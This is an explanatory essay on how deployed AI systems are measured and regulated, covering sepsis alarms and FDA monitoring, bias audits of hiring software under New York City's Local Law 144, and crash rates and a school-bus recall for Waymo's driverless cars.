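Two studies reached conflicting results on silencing repeat alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing them for some hours, which greatly reduced the number of alarms in their simulation, though the PPV stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alarm, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suspect that an early false alarm often silenced a later correct one. A hospital should probably test its silencing rule together with the model, because staff see only the alarms that the rule lets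 through.

In Boston, the alarm also performed differently by age, which the averages didn't show. With the same threshold, it caught 67% of cases in patients over 69 but wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis. In patients under 34, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of cases, though this last figure is uncertain because the group had just 54 cases. Wong and colleagues compared AUROC values at their four sites and found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' sepsis rates would explain. However, two groups can have similar AUROCs even if a single threshold gives them very different detection and false alarm rates.

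### Alarms that change the outcome

Both 2026 studies used versions of a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. A patient counts as a case if organ function worsens around the time clinicians suspect an infection, as shown by their taking a culture and giving antibiotics. The ground truth therefore depends partly on staff decisions, which the alarm is meant to influence.

Suppose an alarm flags 1,000 patients and 130 of them have sepsis, so its PPV is 13%. Because of the alarm, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for another 100 of the flagged patients, whose organs are failing for some other reason. These patients now meet the definition, and the measured PPV rises to 23% although the model is no better. The feedback can also make the alarm look worse than it is. If early antibiotics prevent organ damage in 30 of the 130 patients with sepsis, those 30 never meet the definition, and the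 hospital records some of its most useful alarms as false.

Patients whom both the alarm and the doctors missed aren't counted as sepsis cases, because nobody ordered the treatment that would have identified them. So the measured sensitivity is probably too high.

Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think that feedback did not distort their results much. The rate of sepsis at each site stayed in line with past years after the new version went live, and staff had already been receiving alarms from the old one. But the rate could also have stayed steady because extra cases created by the alarm offset cases it prevented. A cleaner method is to run the model silently, producing scores that nobody sees, as the Boston hospitals did. Silent testing ends when the hospital switches the alarm on, however, and later drift is then hard to separate from the alarm's effects. To learn whether the alarm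 helps patients, a hospital would have to compare similar patients treated with and without it.

### The FDA and monitoring after release

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, sought public comment on monitoring AI devices. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) points out that developers test many of these devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. The agency asked which metrics people use, where they get their data, what triggers a closer look and how users affect performance. It was most interested in methods already used at scale.

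The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wanted the companies that sell AI tools to do the monitoring. In its letter, AHA (2025), the association argues that hospitals often can't see inside the tools and that small rural hospitals lack the staff. This is reasonable, but the sepsis results suggest that vendors can't do the monitoring alone. Finding that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37 required local data.

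The association also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support, which is software whose recommendations a clinician reviews independently. US law already excludes some of these tools from the definition of a medical device. A broad exemption could cover alarms much like Epic's, even though the second version of Epic's alarm calculates its score from 66 features, which a nurse has little chance of reviewing independently.

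The letter's best point is that the FDA's incident reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for a model whose patients no longer resemble its training data. When a sepsis alarm fails to go off, the software hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and the hospital is likely to attribute a death to the infection.

The request has not yet led to any monitoring requirement. The FDA later contracted ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, to track how AI devices perform in use, and ECRI announced the award on 3 December (ECRI, 2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that it was looking for hospitals to help develop the method (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The plan includes 12 months of data and public dashboards, but ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until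 March 2027 (Yesil, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, 2026). Yesil reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

Schabacker also questioned the common assurance that a human checks the output. If a hospital requires a clinician to look at each X-ray an AI system has read, a quick glance satisfies the rule. The rule doesn't require anyone to measure how often the clinician catches a serious mistake. He wants hospitals to audit these checks and to decide beforehand who may switch a tool off.

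### Updates under an approved change plan

A manufacturer normally has to ask the FDA for a new review before significantly changing a device. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model that needs regular retraining. The agency therefore accepts a "predetermined change control plan", which it reviews together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

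The maker of a sepsis alarm could plan to retrain it every year on each hospital's recent patients. The plan might allow a release only if the new version catches at least 60% of sepsis cases in three months of data that the developers did not use, with a positive predictive value (PPV) no lower than before. If the new version fails, the hospital keeps the old one. Extending the alarm from adults to children would be outside the plan and need a new review.

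A change plan depends on a sound test of each new version. If the labels come from patients whose treatment the previous version influenced, a new version could pass by learning that version's effects. One remedy is to have doctors review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never set off an alarm.

Generative AI strains the arrangement further. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory expert's analysis, notes that current quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative system's performance may drift without one. The manufacturer may also depend on another company's general-purpose model, which might have to be monitored too, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). Even so, the telemedicine group ATA Action has asked the FDA to use change plans for generative devices (Pennic,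 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

### Clinical tasks with and without accepted tests

Medicine has standard metrics for yes-or-no questions whose answers can eventually be checked. If software looks for a fracture on an X-ray, a later scan can show whether it was right, and developers report sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Sepsis prediction uses the same metrics, but without agreement on which cases to count or what time window to use. The review *Transforming sepsis management* adds that the AUROC is not enough for clinical use, and that hospitals also need the sensitivity and PPV at the threshold where the alarm will go off.

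Written reports are harder to score. One radiology report may contain twenty correct statements but omit a tumour, while another may describe the tumour correctly in unusual wording. A score based on matching words would favour the first report. In September 2026, the FDA gave Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a method that uses several language models to evaluate AI-written reports, and to test it on a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*).

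A jury of models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of serious errors and the jury decides by majority vote. The jury misses about 10% of these errors if the models' mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same ones. Language models learn from similar data, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between, and researchers need radiologists' judgements to measure it.

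AI-written notes of a patient's visit have no comparable accepted test. The reference for comparison would be a perfect note, and doctors differ on what to include. Counting how often doctors correct the draft is possible, but a draft that a busy doctor signs without reading would count as having no errors. Omissions are especially easy to overlook, because a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

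Developers can test a system's medical advice in several ways. Exam questions have an answer key, but they supply all the relevant facts, while a real patient may not mention chest pain until asked. Doctors can grade longer conversations, but they may disagree, as the three psychiatrists did over the safety of mental health responses. A system can therefore do well on one test and badly on another, and there is no agreed way to decide which result matters more.

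On 18 August, the FDA announced a discussion paper outlining a possible approach (FDA, 2026). According to Lenz, the agency is considering an assessment modelled on medical training. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety. It would then have to perform well in more realistic conditions, for example when tested using real patients' past records, with actors playing patients, or in a silent trial like the one in Boston. How demanding the assessment is would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

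Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should decide what result is good enough when a device can give many different answers to the same question. This is probably the hardest part, and more test questions won't solve it. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the FDA now plans to draft guidance on generative AI in its 2027 fiscal year and to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime, a draft since January 2025.

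The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this for other devices. Doing it now would be risky because ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part in the monitoring.

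## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City has chosen a bias metric for hiring software and made its use compulsory. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021 and the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the law was the first to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

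### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rules for the audits. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

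Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 8 of 20 from another. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the smaller group's impact ratio is 0.80.

People usually compare the ratio with 0.8 because of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for all kinds of hiring tests. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disadvantage to a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

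Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In one of the DCWP's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer that published this result could keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### Small groups and arbitrary cut-offs

If the tool in the first example selects one fewer person from the small group, 7 of 20 instead of 8, the ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.70. A fair tool that gave everyone a 50% chance of selection would, by chance, select 7 or fewer of 20 applicants about 13% of the time and appear to violate the four-fifths rule. In another of the DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

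With large groups the rule can be too lenient. If a tool selects 10,000 of 20,000 men and 8,500 of 20,000 women, the ratio of 0.85 passes the rule, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 1,500 people.

The DCWP lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify the omission and still report the category's size and selection rate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Reporting the ratio with a confidence interval would be better, because readers could see both the result and how little anyone can conclude from 17 applicants.

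Tools that score applicants instead of selecting them are also difficult to audit, because the auditor needs a cut-off. The DCWP first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then settled on comparing the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, use theoretical examples to argue that both metrics underestimate bias. For instance, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the top 200, and because the men's scores are more spread out, these are 140 men and 60 women. At this cut-off, the ratio is 0.43.

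### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether the selected candidates can do the job. A tool that chose people by lottery would have a ratio close to 1, given enough applicants. A tool that misjudged everyone's language skills could also get an excellent audit result if it made the same mistakes with every group.

The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in the EEOC's first settlement over discriminatory hiring software, after its system automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 could have missed this problem, because the law doesn't require comparing applicants by age. Disability is missing too, and would be hard to add because US law restricts what employers may ask about it before offering someone a job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software to automate these audits, list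 demographic inclusiveness among the problems that other legislatures should address (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

The ratio doesn't count people who never apply. If an online advertisement reaches mostly men, 400 men and 40 women might apply. A tool that selects half of each group has a ratio of 1.00, but the employer still interviews ten times as many men as women. The ratio also doesn't cover decisions made after the tool's selection, when a recruiter may reject everyone from one group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

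### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Comparing error rates between groups, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects, could improve the audits. But a tool usually can't equalise every type of error rate across groups.

This conflict became famous through a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years, the software had labelled about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, because roughly six in ten defendants labelled higher risk were arrested again, whether they were Black or white.

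Both calculations were correct. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that the two kinds of fairness generally can't hold together. Northpointe was relying on a form of calibration, which means that a given score implies the same probability of the outcome in every group. For a tool that only says yes or no, the closest equivalent is an equal PPV, here the share of positive verdicts that are correct. ProPublica wanted equal error rates. The quantities are linked:

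false positive rate = sensitivity × (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV)

If two groups have different base rates but the same sensitivity and positive predictive value, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to a language model that ranks CVs as much as to COMPAS.

In hiring, the base rate is the share of applicants who are qualified. Suppose 100 of 200 applicants in group A are qualified, and 50 of 200 in group B. The table shows one tool's results for group A and two possible results for group B.

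| | Group A | Group B with equal PPV | Group B with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20 of 100 | 10 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With equal PPV, an interviewer can trust the tool's choices equally in both groups, but an unqualified person in group A is three times as likely to get an interview as one in group B. Equal error rates remove that difference, but then almost half of the people selected from group B are unqualified. Neither version satisfies the four-fifths rule, which would require the tool to select 80 people from group B, at least 30 of them unqualified.

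Which of these is fairest depends partly on whether the figures for who is qualified can be trusted. If those figures come from prejudiced managers' ratings, a tool with equal PPV may reproduce the prejudice. COMPAS had a similar problem, since an arrest is only a proxy for a crime and depends on where the police look.

Employers also never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, just as banks don't learn whether the borrowers they refused would have repaid. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it only requires counting, and this is probably the best technical argument for it.

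### The lack of a benchmark for hiring tools

Hiring has no accepted benchmark that would let employers compare tools before using them on real people. Local Law 144 allows auditors to use test data when an employer doesn't have enough historical data, and the DCWP doesn't prescribe what the test data should look like. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so it didn't test the hiring tool at all. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

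A better method, which researchers first used on human recruiters, is to submit identical applications under different names and see whether the response changes. This can detect a tool that reacts to names, but not one that rejects more mothers because it penalises career gaps, since both copies of the application contain the same gap. A more complete benchmark would need a large set of applications and reliable evidence of how well each person did the job. A set made for nurses would be of little use for testing a tool used to hire lorry drivers.

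The size of a disparity may also be the wrong thing to look for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of language models focus on consequential settings such as hiring, and that established practice relies on numerical disparities. The study instead samples everyday activities and examines whether the size of a disparity reflects how important people think the case is.

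### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. With some follow-up emails, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders can't check how much weight each company gives the output. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because a missing audit could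 mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that it has no tool that the law covers.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit could be rational, because fines under Local Law 144 run to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. The threat of federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, but applicants can still sue.

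Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 9 out of 386, because it counts audits with at least one low ratio, while the earlier figure counts individual ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and occur at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. A reader who looks only at the lowest ratio in each audit will therefore find many apparent violations that are due to chance.

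Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the ratios left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the results could change if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question:

lowest selection rate = selected / (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest selection rate = (selected + missing applicants) / (known applicants + missing applicants)

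The DCWP's example with the 17 Native American women includes 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all of them were women, the ratio for women, officially 0.98, could be from 0.81 to 1.17. For Native American women, the range would be 0.05 to 1.84, which is so wide that it is practically uninformative. Across the real audits, 70% of ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this case is unlikely, and the figure drops to 28% if the applicants with missing data resemble the others in race and sex.

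Auditors did not apply the definition consistently. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so an audit posted on one company's website may include little or no data about that company's own applicants.

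### Enforcement

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP.

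The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most applicants cannot know that a tool rejected them, and those who suspect it may not reach the right office. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, add that the DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's office concluded that the DCWP had this power but rarely used it.

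### Whether a crude number is better than none

Wright and colleagues criticise the law but also partly defend it. It has forced some employers to measure outcomes, discuss what their software does and ask whether they need it. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. The law also created a market for auditors, and people could discover how much data the audits were missing only because the audits were published. Few people would have learned any of this if the city had waited for a perfect metric before passing the law.

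A misleading audit result can be worse than none if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used only test data and displayed every result in green, and a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. If employers publish mainly favourable results, the public record will make hiring software look fairer than it is. Applicants also can't use the results to choose sensibly, because no law requires employers to publish a baseline for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

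The defence seems right about measurement, but not about how the city organised publication. Most of the damage comes from letting employers decide whether they are covered and where to post the results. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all audits in one public place. With those changes, even a crude ratio would help identify which tools need a closer look.

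### The law and its imitators in late 2026

Local Law 144 remains in force with the same metric, and employers still disagree with the city about its scope. The accounting firm PwC commissioned an audit of a new tool and published it as *Independent bias audit* (2026). The audit was completed in May and used 95,715 records of past applications, but in it PwC reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its use of the tool.

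Enforcement may become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the DCWP has a more aggressive commissioner (Sam Levine), more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A larger staff could correct the superficial reviews that the Comptroller criticised, but it wouldn't change what the impact ratio measures.

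The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that, without comprehensive national legislation, states and cities are writing their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify workers and applicants. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and make an employer's testing for bias relevant evidence in a dispute. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the resulting obligations as increasingly complex. Maryland's narrower law requires an applicant's consent before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. None of these three states requires employers to publish an impact ratio. The EU, which classes hiring software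 as high-risk, relies instead on broader duties for providers and employers.

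## Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the easiest AI systems to measure in public use, because crashes can be counted and compared with the number of miles driven. US police forces have also recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, which provides a baseline that employers don't have to publish for human recruiters. But deaths are still too rare to measure well, and crash rates don't include faults that haven't yet caused a crash.

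### The rule of three

Suppose each mile carries the same small, independent chance p of a death, and a fleet drives n miles without one. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with it at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, by which the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without the event. It explains why 3,000 mushroom photographs without a dangerous mistake could not rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The rule requires countable trials, so it helps little with risks that have no recorded events and no obvious unit of exposure, such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

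*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applies this to driverless cars. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

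Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. At the human rate, 275 million miles would bring three deaths on average. The safer car would average 1.5, which gives it a 78% chance of at least one death. Some comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that accurate measurement might not be possible until many driverless cars were on the roads.

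Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, up from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At about 16 million miles a month, the fleet could cover RAND's distance in a year and a half, but only because it is already carrying passengers.

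Waymo still doesn't publish a separate death rate because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The target of 275 million miles also isn't quite right for Waymo, because it is based on the national death rate, which includes rural highways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault and counts injuries to anyone involved. The table covers all miles up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated by applying the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events, to Waymo's crashes and treating the human rate as exact.

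| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The first row is based on only three crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports, and if it can't get a report in time, it records the severity as unknown. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

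Waymo calculates its human baseline from crash records and mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow, so the results don't apply to winter roads.

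Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The other two rows are not corrected for unreported crashes, so they are probably slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

A driverless fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes, because the fleet records every crash that one of its vehicles is in. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 1.67 driverless incidents per million miles with about 2.1 human crashes, which makes driverless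 cars look closer to human drivers than they should. The paper does warn about two other mismatches: its incidents include near misses, and they come from several states while its mileage covers only California.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter baseline, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data allow a partial check. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models with modern safety equipment.

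Waymo's own staff wrote most of this research, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), whose methods the current figures follow. The most useful independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The study covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the description of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

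For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives city-level reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, the rate was 4% above the human one. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may explain part of the gap.

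### Crash counts without mileage

The study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. According to IIHS, the other companies do not. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive.

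NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, covers crashes in which the automation was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deploys. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report less serious crashes monthly, mainly those with more than $1,000 of damage. Companies don't have to file monthly reports for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises.

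Raw counts from these reports are easy to misread. A company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in 2 million miles, even though it reports five times as many crashes. Before the $1,000 threshold was introduced in 2025, a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash, so a fall in reports since then doesn't necessarily mean safer driving. Of the 736 crashes on public roads that Teoh and colleagues examined, only 22% were serious enough to compare with human crashes reported to the police.

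Most crash reports about driver-assistance systems involve Tesla. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The federal data can't show whether that is correct, because they can be used to count Tesla's reported crashes and sort them by month, severity or type, but not to calculate a crash rate or compare Tesla with human drivers. Comparisons between makers are also unreliable, because some cars transmit crash data automatically while other makers rely on customer complaints. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with better data may therefore report more crashes.

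Even with mileage data, a driver-assistance system would be hard to assess. A human is supposed to correct its mistakes, so the crash rate measures the driver and the software together. If people mostly use the system on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, comparing its crash rate with that of all human driving would make it look safer than it is.

Even without mileage data, researchers can learn something from the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines this mix for every company that reports driverless crashes. If one type of crash falls proportionally more than the total, its share of crashes falls. The method can't detect a change that affects all types equally, because the mix would stay the same even if every type of crash doubled.

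A related method, quasi-induced exposure, estimates how much a car was on the road from the number of crashes in which another driver hit it. This works if being hit is mostly a matter of chance. Teoh and colleagues' results suggest this is only partly true. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. Using those crashes to measure exposure would underestimate Waymo's mileage and shrink the 91% reduction to 85%.

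Better federal data would make most of this work unnecessary. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description, as they did, is unsustainable as fleets grow. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the crash description.

### Proxies for deaths

Because deaths are so rare, people look for a more frequent event that could predict them. One candidate is the disengagement, when a safety driver takes over from the software during a test. Companies testing in California have reported these for years. But the number depends heavily on the route and the driver. If one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and another tells them to wait, the first will have more disengagements and probably safer tests. Companies also can't count disengagements once they remove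 the safety driver.

Minor crashes are more directly related to deaths, but the relation differs between people and software. In Waymo's baseline for human drivers, 58 of every 1,024 injury crashes, or about 6%, caused a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. Many deaths in crashes with human drivers involve speeding, alcohol or unworn seat belts, which are less of a problem in a robotaxi. Using minor crashes to estimate the danger therefore gave too high a figure for Waymo, but it could give too low a figure for a system that parks perfectly and fails at high speed.

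Developers can also use simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause. But human crashes can't include mistakes that only software makes, and the result also depends on how realistically the simulated road users react.

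### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on past it.

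Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The fault therefore did not affect any of the rates in Waymo's comparison, and the crash reporting order did not cover it. Much of the evidence came from a school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras.

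The rate at which driverless cars illegally pass stopped school buses should be measured per encounter with a stopped bus, not per mile. Waymo's public data don't include the number of encounters. Even 600 encounters without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one violation in 200 (the rule of three).

The correction didn't end the problem. The Austin school district counted 19 violations by early December. Five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though the rollout took until 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This may be true, but human drivers are a poor standard here. On 12 January 2026, one Waymo and five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus in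 Austin.

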